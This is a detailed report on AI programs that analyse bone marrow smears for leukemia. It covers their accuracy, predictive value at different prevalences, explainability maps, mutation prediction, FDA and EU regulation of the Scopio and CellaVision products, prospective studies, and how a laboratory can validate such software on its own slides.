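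Dasdelen and colleagues suggest that the program could prevent unnecessary marrow samples. In their laboratory, 13.5% of the patients who had marrow taken had only reactive changes, and following the program's advice would have lowered this to 8.7%. About 20 people in the test set would have avoided the procedure. But with a sensitivity of 94%, the program would also have advised against a marrow sample in about 16 of the 268 patients with cancer. None of them had acute leukemia, but some could have waited longer for a diagnosis. The researchers say that the approach needs prospective testing first.

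The program is less reliable at naming the leukemia than at flagging it. It misclassified 9 of the 37 AML cases as MDS. All the AML patients it misclassified had under 20% myeloblasts in their blood, though they could have had more in their marrow. This mistake doesn't affect the decision to take a marrow sample, since both diagnoses call for one, but it could lead to the wrong treatment if the program's output were used as the final diagnosis.

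In one outside collection, with 129 AML patients and 60 donors, cAItomorph labelled 94% of the leukemias as acute leukemia. In a second, with 106 AML patients and a visibly different stain, it labelled only 76% correctly. The first collection came from the same Munich laboratory, so it did little to test how cAItomorph performs with other stains and equipment.

The program flagged all 106 patients in the second collection as having some kind of cancer. But everyone in that collection had leukemia, so a program that treated the unfamiliar stain as a sign of cancer would have got the same result.

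### Fewer patients with leukemia, more false alarms

Even a program that keeps its sensitivity and specificity at a new hospital can become much less useful there if fewer patients have the disease. Its positive predictive value, which is precision counted in patients instead of cells, is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of tested patients who have the disease. In the ALLocate test it was 45%, because the researchers collected almost as many AML smears as normal ones. The table applies ALLocate's overall results to 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence. It counts every misclassified normal smear as a false alarm, although some may have fallen between the two cutoffs.

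| Patients with AML | AML found | AML missed | False alarms | Flagged patients who have AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 424 | 24 | 91 | 82% |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 148 | 39% |
| 2% | 19 | 1 | 162 | 10% |

When 45% of the patients tested have AML, four out of five flagged patients have it. If only 2% have it, the same device is wrong about nine out of ten patients it flags. Treating the flag as a diagnosis would then be a mistake most of the time, but a hospital could probably still use it to choose which smears to send to an expert, who would look at 181 smears instead of 1,000.

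The specificity would probably be lower too, because many patients without AML would have reactive marrow or MDS. If ALLocate correctly classified only 70% of patients without AML, the positive predictive value at 10% prevalence would fall from 39% to 26%.

Many studies report accuracy or AUC on groups of similar size, and neither figure shows this effect. Developers could report the expected number of false alarms per 1,000 patients at the kind of hospital they want to sell to.

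### What an attention map can prove

Developers often respond to doubts about a program's hidden rules with a picture showing which cells most influenced the result. An attention map shows how much weight the program gave each cell. An occlusion map tests the program more directly by covering one part of the image at a time and recording how much the prediction changes.

These maps can expose a bad rule, such as one that relies on empty glass or dirt. In AML patients, Singi and colleagues found that blasts were 2.5 times as common among the 10% of cells with the highest attention as among all cells. In hairy cell leukemia, a rare cancer of B cells, the model also ranked the leukemic cells highly. Pathologists recognized many of the highest-ranked cells as hairy cells, although the encoder's own classifier, which had no category for hairy cells, had labeled them blasts or monocytes.

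But a high weight doesn't show why a cell mattered. The map would highlight the same blast whether the program was responding to the texture of its chromatin or the shade of blue in its nucleus. If all the leukemia slides came from one laboratory, a program could rely on that laboratory's stain, which colors every cell, and still produce a sensible-looking map. Li, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification*, warn that most methods of this type ignore such confounding factors and learn false associations. They studied tissue slides, but blood and marrow programs combine their images in much the same way.

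Occlusion maps have a different weakness. If an image contains 50 similar blasts, covering one barely changes the prediction, so each looks unimportant even if the program depends on them all.

In the Dresden MDS study, the occlusion maps highlighted nuclei, including some in cells that hematologists considered normal. The maps also showed that the network did not use missing granules in neutrophils, a well-known sign of dysplasia. The researchers suggest that the network may have found signs of MDS in the nuclei that are too subtle for people to see, but the nuclei could also differ because of the patients' age or the handling of the slides. Testing whether the signs are real would require describing them, having hematologists who don't know the diagnosis score them in new patients, and checking whether the scores predict MDS.

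### Predicting mutations

The same method can predict a mutation if the developers use the genetic result as the label. The 2021 Dresden study did this for *NPM1*, using the whole image.

| Genetic test | Software: mutated | Software: not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| *NPM1* mutated | 66 | 11 |
| *NPM1* not mutated | 24 | 149 |

The AUC was 0.92, so the cells' appearance carries some information about the mutation. A plausible explanation is that the normal NPM1 protein helps build the nucleolus, and the mutation moves the protein out of the nucleus. The occlusion maps linked prominent nucleoli to unmutated *NPM1*. In one case, the software's prediction contradicted the recorded mutation status but was correct, because someone had entered the genetic result incorrectly.

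The software was wrong about 24 of the 90 patients it classified as having the mutation and 11 of the 160 it classified as not having it. The patients it missed tended to have a smaller share of mutated gene copies and more often had AML caused by earlier cancer treatment.

*IDH1* mutations seem harder to predict. Drugs such as ivosidenib work against AML with this mutation, so finding it can change treatment. Eckardt, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning predicts IDH1 mutation status in acute myeloid leukemia*, used marrow slides from 436 patients at four centers in Germany and the United States and reached an AUC of 0.81. Replacing a simple average with attention raised accuracy from 71% to 74%, a gain about as large as the usual variation between test groups. The attention maps showed no specific change in the cells, though the areas with the most attention often lacked mature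 granulocytes.

In this study, 43% of the patients had the mutation, compared with about 8% of AML patients in general. If the software were right for 72% of patients with the mutation and 72% of those without it, roughly its average in the study, only about 18% of the patients it flagged in an ordinary AML clinic would have the mutation. The researchers say the software doesn't replace genetic testing. They tested it only on patients from the same four centers that supplied the training slides.

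The Dresden group has also built models for APL, described in *Deep learning identifies Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia in bone marrow smears* (Eckardt, Schmittmann and colleagues, 2022). It has built others for myeloproliferative neoplasms with *JAK2* and *CALR* mutations, described in *Deep learning differentiates myeloproliferative neoplasms and predicts JAK2 and CALR mutations* (2026).

Some other claims about marrow need checking against their data. *Predicting Genetic Mutations from Single-Cell Bone Marrow Images in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy across four classes, but the images used to predict mutations came from peripheral blood.

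Better networks will probably improve these figures, but they can't make a smear equivalent to a genetic test. A mutation's effect on a cell's appearance varies with the patient's other mutations and the share of cells that carry it, and different mutations can produce cells that look the same. When a classification defines a disease by its mutation, as with *NPM1*-mutated AML, a program that reads only the smear can estimate how likely the disease is, but the laboratory has to find the mutation to confirm it.

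### What remains for triage

These programs could be useful while the patient waits for genetic results, which can take days or weeks. If they ran as soon as the slide was scanned, they could move a suspicious case to the front of the queue or alert a hematologist at night. For suspected APL, they could prompt an urgent test for *PML::RARA*. False alarms would take up some of an expert's time and perhaps lead to extra tests, but that is worth accepting if the software gets a patient with APL treated a day earlier.

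Doctors can use a high score to speed up a genetic test, but they shouldn't skip the test because the score is low. If they had skipped genetic testing for the patients whom the Dresden model classified as *NPM1*-unmutated, they would have missed 11 mutations in 77 patients.

This rule is hardest to follow where hematopathologists are scarce and the software is most needed. Yan and colleagues cite estimates of 0.1 to 1.3 hematopathologists per million people in sub-Saharan Africa, where a cheap device could help a clinic decide which patients to send to a distant hospital. In the example with 10% prevalence, about 1 in 140 patients with a negative result would still have AML. That rate is low, but untreated AML can kill within weeks, so a patient with unexplained low blood counts would need a referral even after a negative result.

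## What have regulators required before these systems are sold?

The marrow software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized on March 22, 2024, is intended to do much less than these diagnosis predictors. It finds cells and suggests labels for them, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. It is authorized for use with Scopio's X100 and X100HT scanners.

### A device with no predecessor

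The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices only have to meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices usually need premarket approval. Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

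Scopio had used the 510(k) route for peripheral blood smears in 2020 and 2022, according to MedTech Dive, but there was no authorized marrow device to use for comparison. A new type of device falls into class III automatically unless the manufacturer asks the FDA to classify it through the De Novo process. Under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the agency can choose class II if it has enough information to write special controls that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA chose class II for Scopio's marrow device in decision DEN230034.

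According to the FDA's decision summary, *X100 with Full Field Bone Marrow Aspirate (BMA) Application* (copy hosted by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics), a false positive could lead to a wrong diagnosis or unnecessary treatment, and a false negative could delay or prevent a diagnosis. The special controls address both risks by requiring the manufacturer to document analytical and clinical studies and to describe the device's limitations in its labeling.

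Competitors can now use the 510(k) route with Scopio's product as the comparison, if they meet the same controls. They will probably copy the design of Scopio's studies. As of May 2026, *FDA Product Code SAL*, a page in a database of FDA decisions, still listed Scopio's as the only device of this type.

FDA authorization doesn't necessarily mean that American laboratories can buy the software. In April 2026, Scopio Labs still stated on its website that the marrow application was not commercially available in the United States for diagnostic use. Norouziani and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 12% of US pathology laboratories have adopted whole-slide imaging, almost entirely for tissue.

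### What the authorization covers

The FDA's *Product Classification* calls this type of product an "automated cell locating device" and describes it as a prescription device that also helps operators identify and classify each cell. Scopio's version suggests a few results and leaves the rest to the operator.

| Software suggests a result | Operator assesses without a suggestion |
|---|---|
| Quality of the smear, including dilution with blood | Auer rods |
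| Blasts: under 5%, 5–19%, or 20% and over | Granules and nuclear shape of blasts |
| Plasma cells: under 10%, or 10% and over | Dysplasia in red cell precursors, granulocytes and megakaryocytes |
| Ratio of granulocyte-line to red-cell-line cells | Share and appearance of monocytes |

The system suggests a range for the blast percentage, and none of the ranges begins or ends at the 10% cutoff. A patient with 6% blasts and one with 16% get the same suggestion, although under the ICC the first has MDS and the second has MDS/AML if neither has a defining genetic abnormality. The operator has to make that distinction from the cells. Detecting Auer rods, which could prompt an urgent test for APL, also depends entirely on the operator.

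The authorization doesn't cover diagnosing leukemia, naming its subtype, predicting a mutation or reporting a result without human involvement. It also applies only to Scopio's scanners. These compute each image from several photographs taken under different lighting, so the evidence doesn't apply to the same software used on another company's images.

A qualified operator must "review, confirm or modify classification of each cell" before releasing the report. This is stricter than requiring a look through the blast gallery. *Performance Evaluation of a Novel Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Microscopy System* (Bagg, Raess and colleagues, 2024), the published account of Scopio's clinical study, reports that the system provided an average of 1,385 cells per specimen. At one second per cell, checking all of them would take 23 minutes and checking a sample of 500 about 8, so a busy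 operator will be tempted to check fewer.

Operators can also hide the software's suggestions and assess the images on their own, which prevents anchoring.

### Scanning the same slide 80 times

Scopio first had to show that the system gives consistent results. At one site, the company scanned 12 slides four times a day for 20 days, for 960 scans in total. In a second study, it scanned nine slides 60 times each, using four scanners across three sites. Both studies used the software's own labels, before any operator corrected them.

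The next table shows five of the slides. The last column gives the range that should contain about 95% of the scans if the results follow a bell curve.

| Slide | Average blast share | Standard deviation (points) | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal marrow, three sites | 4.6% | 0.9 | 2.8–6.4% |
| Blood cancer, one site | 12.2% | 4.3 | 3.7–20.7% |
| Residual blood cancer, one site | 18.0% | 1.5 | 15.1–20.9% |
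| Blood cancer, one site | 22.6% | 2.8 | 17.1–28.0% |
| Blood cancer, three sites | 61.0% | 4.6 | 52.0–70.0% |

The variation at 61% is harmless, because every scan would show far more than 20% blasts. But about a third of the scans of the normal marrow would show 5% blasts or more. For the slide that averaged 12.2%, the software could suggest any of its three ranges, depending on the scan. That slide's standard deviation is about three times what chance would produce if each scan counted 500 different cells.

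The software also found an average of 54% plasma cells on that slide, and 43% on the slide with 22.6% blasts. Both patients probably had multiple myeloma, in which so many true blasts would be unusual. The most likely explanation is that the software labeled some immature plasma cells as blasts, more often in some scans than in others. An experienced operator would probably recognize the problem from the many plasma cells. But if the software had mislabeled the same cells in every scan, the slide would have passed this test easily.

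The decision summary states that all results met acceptance criteria set in advance, but it doesn't give the criteria. Bagg and colleagues required a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 20% for "discrete" measurements and a standard deviation below 5 percentage points for "differential" ones, which presumably include the cell percentages. They report that every result was within these limits.

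This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's tables, where the plasma cell percentages of two slides have standard deviations of 6.2 and 6.3 points across the three sites. The company may have applied the limit differently for the FDA. A limit of 5 points is also very loose for blasts, since a slide with a true blast share of 15% could meet it with results ranging from about 5% to 25%.

### The comparison with the microscope

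For the clinical study, operators examined 615 Romanowsky-stained smears at the University of Pennsylvania, Oregon Health & Science University and Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center. Another 180 smears, stained with Prussian blue to show iron, brought the total to 795.

Scopio submitted the results to the FDA. Fierce Biotech describes the study as the company's, and the lead investigator was Adam Bagg, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania.

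| Romanowsky-stained smears | Number |
|---|---|
| Blood cancer visible in the marrow | 180 |
| Residual blood cancer | 180 |
| Normal-looking marrow | 180 |
| Benign conditions | 15 |
| Inadequate or diluted samples | 60 |

The study included far more diseased marrow than DeepHeme's training set did. Its 180 samples with residual cancer are a strength, because blast counts near 5% are common and important after treatment. Its weakness is that only 15 smears came from patients with benign conditions, even though software often raises false alarms on reactive marrow. The summary also omits how many patients had AML, ALL or APL.

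Two operators at each site read every smear from that site. Each operator first read the smear on the Scopio system, correcting the software's suggestions as needed, and then read it under a microscope at least three weeks later. The analysis compared each operator's two results for the same smear.

The FDA published only percentages with confidence intervals, but these are precise enough to recover the numbers behind them.

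| Blast cutoff | At or above it under the microscope | Also at or above it on screen | Below it under the microscope | At or above it on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 313 | 292 (93.3%) | 777 | 98 (12.6%) |
| 20% | 216 | 198 (91.7%) | 874 | 32 (3.7%) |

The two methods gave results on different sides of the 5% cutoff in 119 of 1,090 readings (11%), and on different sides of the 20% cutoff in 50 (5%). In most of the disagreements at 5%, the blast count was higher on screen. A quarter of the 390 readings with at least 5% blasts on screen were below 5% under the microscope. In a clinic where only 10% of samples reach 5% under the microscope, the same error rates would make more than half of the digital results of at least 5% false alarms, judged by the microscope. A false alarm could mean another marrow sample and weeks of worry for a patient thought to be in remission.

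Some of this disagreement is due to chance. Scopio also calculated how often two operators disagreed when both used a microscope, which would be the fair benchmark, but the decision summary doesn't include the result.

Two operators reading 615 smears should produce 1,230 readings, so about 140 are missing from the blast analysis. The 60 inadequate or diluted smears could account for up to 120 of them. Leaving these out is reasonable, since labs should not report a precise blast percentage from a bad sample, but it means the 93% and 92% apply to readable smears, as the correlations in Rome did. Bagg and colleagues report that the system provided between 0 and 3,131 cells per specimen.

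The confidence intervals are also slightly too narrow because they were calculated as if the 1,090 readings were independent, although most smears had two readings each. At the 20% cutoff, the published interval for sensitivity is 87% to 95%, but it should perhaps be as wide as 85% to 96%.

Scopio also compared the digital results with patients' medical records for part of the sample, drawn from two of the three hospitals. This test was better in one respect, because it did not compare the operators with themselves. The digital result also reached the cutoff in 92% of samples with a recorded blast share of at least 5%, and in 89% of those with a recorded share of at least 20%. These results are close to the main ones, so the operators' personal habits are less likely to explain the good agreement.

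Scopio Labs' leaflet *Performance Evaluation of a Novel Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Microscopy System* reports high accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for blasts in AML and in a combined group of MDS and myeloproliferative neoplasms, but the six figures range from 73% to 98%, and the lowest are not high for a blast count. When Bagg and colleagues combined all the features that operators assessed on Romanowsky-stained smears, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 93%. These averages mix blasts with features such as megakaryocyte shape, so they provide little evidence about performance in leukemia.

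### What the studies leave untested

The consistency studies used the software's labels before operators corrected them, while the clinical study used the corrected results. The published summary therefore doesn't show how accurate the software is on its own. A sensitivity of 93% could come from accurate software that needed few corrections, or from inaccurate software whose errors were caught by diligent operators. A laboratory needs to know which, because its own operators may have less time for corrections than those in a study.

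Bagg and colleagues report that operators accepted an average of 87% of the fields the software selected for analysis, and for some specimens accepted none. The published results don't show how many wrong cell labels the operators corrected or missed.

The FDA recognized that the software could choose the wrong area, leave relevant cells out of the review or suggest the wrong cell type. Its main safeguard against all three errors is to require a trained operator who follows the labeling. This is sensible, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that people won't catch every error, and the study didn't measure how often operators missed one.

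The daily quality check has a similar gap. It tests whether the software finds marrow particles and megakaryocytes, but doesn't directly test whether it recognizes blasts. A batch of stain that made lymphocytes look like blasts could pass, because particles and megakaryocytes are large and easy to find.

### The European route

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a diagnostic device. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017 sorts these devices into classes A to D, with D the highest risk. Tests used to diagnose or stage cancer generally belong in class C. Before such a product can be certified, an independent organization called a notified body must audit the manufacturer's quality system and check technical files.

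The manufacturer must provide evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. Scientific validity means that what the device measures is linked to the disease, and the link between blasts and leukemia is not in dispute. Analytical performance means that the device measures correctly and consistently, and clinical performance means that its results match the patients' condition. After launch, the manufacturer must keep collecting performance data and update its safety report at least once a year. It must also write a public summary of safety and performance.

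CellaVision's marrow application received its CE mark in class C on December 8, 2025. LabMedica reports that it runs on the company's DC-1 analyzer, finds suitable areas of the smear, photographs them at 100× magnification and sorts the cells into 17 types. The article doesn't list the types or give accuracy figures. A hospital considering the product should ask whether promonocytes have their own category, because they count as blasts, and how many of the test patients had acute leukemia.

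Scopio's marrow application has had a CE mark since late 2022, more than a year before the FDA's decision. Outsiders can learn more from the FDA's process, though, because the agency publishes a summary of the studies it relied on, while Europe's notified bodies generally keep their assessments confidential.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI in a diagnostic device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, as it must for class C devices. For such AI, the manufacturer will also have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use sufficiently representative training data, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act requires that these overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The special controls in the FDA's summary do not include this requirement.

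The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. Products already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the current versions of both marrow applications may not have to comply.

### When the software changes

A company that retrains its network on new cells may improve one result and worsen another. If the update comes between a patient's two visits, the reported blast percentage could rise without any change in the marrow.

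In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to ask the FDA instead to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new application.

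This suits software that must be updated to handle new stains or rare cells. It also makes the choice of test patients more important, because an update could pass on its average results and still do worse in patients with APL. The decision summary for Scopio's marrow application doesn't describe such a plan.

### Authorization and better care

The FDA concluded that the device's benefits outweigh its risks, and listed fewer mistakes, such as underestimating blast counts, among the possible benefits. The device may reduce such mistakes, but the main clinical study couldn't show this because it treated the microscope result as correct. In some of the 98 apparent false positives at the 5% cutoff, the operator may have found blasts on screen after missing them under the microscope.

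A later Scopio clearance, for peripheral blood, came closer to testing the software's contribution. On June 27, 2025, the FDA cleared new features that suggest grades for abnormal red cells and warn of clumped platelets. According to Innolitics' *X100/X100HT with Full Field Peripheral Blood Smear (PBS) Application*, trained examiners at three sites assessed 1,200 slides with and without the software's suggestions, a comparison the marrow summary does not report.

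A more accurate count wouldn't prove that patients do better. The count is one of several results that doctors combine, and a correction from 24% to 27% blasts is unlikely to change anyone's treatment. To show a benefit, researchers would have to measure what happens to patients, such as how soon those with APL start treatment, how many need a second marrow sample, or how many receive chemotherapy for a relapse they don't have.

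The FDA doesn't usually ask for trials of patient outcomes for a laboratory instrument. A good argument for this approach is that such trials are slow and expensive, and a trained operator using this system can still go back to the microscope. Requiring them for every cell counter would probably keep useful tools out of laboratories that are short of experts. But a hospital that buys the system because it is authorized is relying on evidence that trained operators usually reach the same blast category on screen as under the microscope.

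## How much has been tested prospectively, and what should a laboratory check before use?

Scopio's study for the FDA included equal numbers of smears with visible cancer, residual cancer and normal-looking marrow. A laboratory's routine samples are a different mix, with more reactive marrow and more badly made smears. A hospital also needs to know whether using the software changes anything for its patients.

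### Five steps of evidence

| Step | Question | Marrow smears so far |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Does the software work on other patients from the hospital that trained it? | Most published models |
| External validation | Does it work on another hospital's slides? | A minority, including DeepHeme and ALLocate |
| Unselected routine samples | Does it work on whatever arrives, including bad smears? | A few studies, mainly in Munich, Rome and Havířov |
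| Blinded prospective comparison | How does a fixed version do on the next patients, if nobody treating them sees its results? | One large registered study, with published results only for blood |
| Effects on care | Do patients get the right treatment sooner, or live longer? | Apparently none |

The reviews agree that most marrow studies stop at an early stage of validation, though none gives an exact count for each stage. De Marchi and colleagues graded AML tools of all kinds on their own five-level scale, from discovery to regulatory authorization. They found hundreds of models at the two lowest levels, which require no outside data, and none in prospective clinical evaluation as of April 2026.

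Even the higher grades are generous. The only unauthorized marrow smear program graded as externally validated is the Dresden model for *NPM1*, and the evidence listed for it is a test group from the same multicenter data set. Scopio's marrow system has the top grade because the FDA authorized it, but a product can reach that grade without a prospective study.

There has been a little prospective testing, if blood smears count as well as bone marrow smears. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prospectively evaluated the MC-100i analyzer, although the team included staff of its maker, Mindray.

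In *Models for the marrow*, Ghete, Kock and colleagues (2024) reviewed programs for marrow smears published from 2019 to 2024 and found that few had been tested on outside data. Nearly every team used its own images, task and statistics, so nobody can rank the programs by their published scores. Some tests were tiny. One team trained a program on marrow without cancer and checked how well it recognized blasts in three patients with AML.

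Prospective testing is also scarce in the rest of medical AI. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 review of 4,667 medical AI studies that classed 88.2% as preclinical and 2.4% as randomized trials. Only about 12 of the roughly 112 randomized trials were in oncology, although roughly 1,500 of the studies concerned cancer.

### Biases that recur

Reviewers often use QUADAS-2 to assess diagnostic studies for bias in patient selection, the conduct of the new test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. Marrow studies have had problems in all four areas.

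Many studies use patients whose diseases are too easy to tell apart. Five of the studies covered by *Deep learning enhances acute lymphoblastic leukemia diagnosis and classification* used the same public collection, which has 90 marrow images from patients with ALL and 100 from patients with myeloma. One of the five reported 100% accuracy. But lymphoblasts and plasma cells usually look quite different, and doctors rarely have to choose between these two diagnoses from a smear. Five good results on the same collection are also much weaker evidence than five good results from different hospitals.

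People often help the software by selecting the areas of the smear it analyzes. In the Dresden MDS study, *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms*, hematologists selected the area of each smear by hand, and the researchers warn that accuracy may drop on lower-quality areas. The reference standard can also be biased if the experts who set it have already seen the software's labels.

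Finally, researchers leave out samples that the software can't handle. De Marchi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a program used routine blood tests instead of smears. It recognized APL with an AUC of 0.98 in an international test on 6,206 patients with acute leukemia, but the published AUCs included only cases above a confidence cutoff, which left 71% to 93% of cases unclassified.

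Combining studies doesn't remove biases they share, and the pooled result may not apply to bone marrow smears. De Marchi and colleagues cite a pooled accuracy above 95% for detecting AML, but that figure comes from *Artificial intelligence for the detection of acute myeloid leukemia*, which included only peripheral blood smears.

### BELUGA

The Munich Leukemia Laboratory has come closest to a large prospective test. In 2020 it registered BELUGA, a study for 25,000 participants. In the registry entry, *Better Leukemia Diagnostics Through AI (BELUGA)* (2020), the laboratory says that, to its knowledge, this is the first prospective trial of deep learning for diagnosing blood diseases.

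The Munich Leukemia Laboratory's *BELUGA* (2020) describes a plan to run the software alongside the normal workflow for a year, with its results hidden from the people making the diagnoses. The primary endpoints are the sensitivity and specificity of the diagnosis, the most probable diagnosis, and the time needed to reach it. The secondary endpoints include the effect on the choice of further tests. A German copy of the entry, *Better Leukemia Diagnostics Through AI (BELUGA)*, adds disease-specific values such as the blast count and describes the study as covering marrow smears as well as blood smears and flow cytometry.

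Hiding the results is the right way to compare the software with the laboratory, because neither can influence the other. But the study then can't show what hematologists would do with the software's advice, so any effect on further tests or time to diagnosis is a calculation of what might have happened.

According to the registry entry, the laboratory would use the 25,000 blood smears to train the network before testing whether it was superior, so that number doesn't show how large the test would be. The laboratory also planned to keep retraining the network on new samples. If the software changes during a study, the result doesn't measure the performance of any single version.

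Pohlkamp, Nadarajah and colleagues (2021) reported the first results in *INTEGRATION OF A MACHINE LEARNING-BASED MODEL INTO ROUTINE CYTOMORPHOLOGICAL DIAGNOSTICS*, which covers only peripheral blood, with 1,586 samples. Twelve specialists classified about 98 cells per sample in 5 to 10 minutes. The software classified a median of 500 in 15 seconds, after a 7-minute scan. Its accuracy rose from 89.6% in the first version to 96.6% in the second, which the team trained on only a tenth of the original images.

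Pohlkamp and colleagues conclude that the software outperformed the experts in speed and number of cells, and that it seems to be more sensitive and specific for critical cells. The software did analyze more cells, but the total time was about the same, and they report no sensitivity or specificity for critical cells. Their best evidence is two patients with APL and few abnormal cells in the blood, in whom the software found atypical promyelocytes with a probability of at least 0.98. They don't say whether the specialists had missed these cells, or how many patients without APL the software flagged in the same way. The first version of the software found the cells, and it is unclear whether the more accurate second version would have.

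The registry entry was last updated in December 2024, when the study was still recruiting and the laboratory expected to finish in July 2025. Neither final results nor a comparison on marrow smears seems to have appeared. According to the European Union's project database CORDIS, a newer project with the same laboratory, called LeukoScreen, will measure sensitivity, specificity and speed against the manual workflow, but again on blood.

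### 979 marrow samples in three weeks

In a separate test on marrow, the laboratory took all 979 samples from a three-week period, without selecting by disease or quality (Kornauth, Lupperger and colleagues, 2023, *Automated Cytomorphological Analysis of Bone Marrow Samples*). Other institutions had made 522 of the smears and sent them unstained, and the laboratory made the other 457 from marrow it received. Some samples had spent ten days in transit. Smear preparation therefore varied much more than in most studies, although one laboratory's scanning system photographed all the smears.

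The software found an average of 2,636 cells per sample (range 0 to 10,072). The researchers then excluded 107 samples (10.9%) because of poor scans, poor smears or fewer than 100 cells. They don't report these patients' diagnoses. In Rome, the smears without a usable count all came from patients with leukemia or lymphoma, so the exclusions in Munich may not have been random either.

For the other 872 samples, the software calculated the probability of each of seven findings, such as too many blasts or too many plasma cells. The manual count was the reference for which findings were present.

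| Finding in the manual count | Median score when present | Median score when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts, 20% threshold | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Blasts, 10% threshold | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Blasts, 5% threshold | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Monocytes, 5% threshold | 0.79 | not reported |
| Lymphocytes, 20% threshold | 0.87 | not reported |
| Plasma cells, 10% threshold | 0.87 | not reported |
| Eosinophils, 20% threshold | 0.90 | not reported |

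The software gave its lowest confidence scores to a high blast count, the finding that matters most in leukemia. The median score was 0.60 for patients with at least 20% blasts, many of whom probably had far more, and 0.52 for patients with at least 10%. An alarm set at 0.5 would have caught at least half of these patients, but the medians don't show how many more.

The low scores in patients without excess blasts suggest that the laboratory could set the alarm threshold much lower without too many false positives. To choose a threshold, it would need to know how widely the scores vary in both groups, but Kornauth and colleagues report only medians and give no sensitivity or specificity for any threshold.

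Some of the blasts were probably misclassified as lymphocytes or monocytes. Among patients with at least 20% blasts and a low blast score, the median score was 0.81 for too many lymphocytes and 0.71 for too many monocytes. Morphogo made the same kind of mistake in Harbin. Kornauth and colleagues reasonably call the study preliminary and say that the imaging and the quality checks need more work.

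### Time, decisions and survival

A small study recorded in the ISRCTN trial registry compared hematologists reading bone marrow samples with and without software. Four hematologists read 16 samples on a web platform. For each sample, three had the software's help and one did not. With the software, the average time for a 500-cell count fell 17%, from 26 minutes 26 seconds to 21 minutes 52 seconds, and all four readers were faster.

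The software agreed with the readers' consensus on 83% of 638 blasts and 68% of 139 monocytic cells. These figures may be too high, since three of the four people who formed each consensus had worked with the software's suggestions. The results don't show whether the readers were more accurate with the software's help, or whether any diagnosis changed. Only six of the 16 patients had acute leukemia.

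Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of marrow smear software, or any study of its effect on patients' survival. Researchers could show the software's APL alarm to staff in randomly chosen weeks, hide it in the others, and compare the time from the sample's arrival to the first dose of treatment.

Such a comparison needs roughly 16 × SD² ÷ difference² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the time to treatment has a standard deviation of 24 hours and the alarm shortens it by 8 hours, each group needs about 144 patients with APL. Detecting a fall in early deaths from 25% to 20% would take about 1,100 per group. These figures are invented, and a trial randomized by week would need somewhat more patients. Several large centers could complete the trial of treatment times in a few years. The trial of early deaths is probably too large to be feasible,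 so delay is the more practical outcome to measure.

### Testing the software on local slides

Without such trials, each laboratory has to test the software on its own smears. Shean and Rets (2025), in *Digital Pathology in Hematopathology*, advise testing a scanner on site with slides made in-house, because the manufacturer's figures may not hold there. When they tried several scanners, leftover immersion oil on the coverslips made the failure rate unacceptable. Overhanging labels and scratched or overlapping coverslips also caused failures. A laboratory won't find these problems if it cleans its slides specially for the test.

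Laboratories can start with general guidance. The International Council for Standardization in Haematology's recommendations, published in *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, mainly concern blood smears. The College of American Pathologists recommends validating digital slides with at least 60 cases for each use, and waiting at least two weeks between reading a case on screen and under the microscope. Sixty cases is a reasonable minimum for checking that the images are readable, but if 10% of them were acute leukemias, the laboratory would have tested the software on only six acute leukemia cases.

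A more useful test would include the samples below. The numbers are suggestions for a medium-sized hospital, and one patient can belong to several groups.

| Samples | Number | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive routine marrows, with none left out | 200 | Failed scans and false alarms |
| Blasts between 3% and 7%, at least half after chemotherapy | 40 | False relapse or false remission |
| Blasts between 8% and 12% | 30 | Wrong MDS group |
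| Blasts between 15% and 25% | 40 | AML reported as MDS, or the reverse |
| New AML and ALL | 60 | Missed leukemia |
| APL, including the microgranular form | Every case in the archive | Abnormal promyelocytes spread over several galleries |
| Very dense, diluted or badly spread smears | 30 | A wrong number instead of an error message |
| Reactive marrow, including after G-CSF | 40 | Normal immature cells counted as blasts |

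The consecutive samples show how often the software fails in daily work. If it fails on 16 of 200, the true failure rate is probably between 5% and 13%. The other groups contain far more difficult cases than daily work does, so the laboratory shouldn't use them to estimate how many alarms will be false.

Before testing the software, the laboratory should write down its version, the settings and the results that would count as a pass. One person then counts each smear under the microscope without seeing the software's labels, and another corrects the labels on screen. The laboratory should save the software's count before and after correction, and keep every failed sample in the results.

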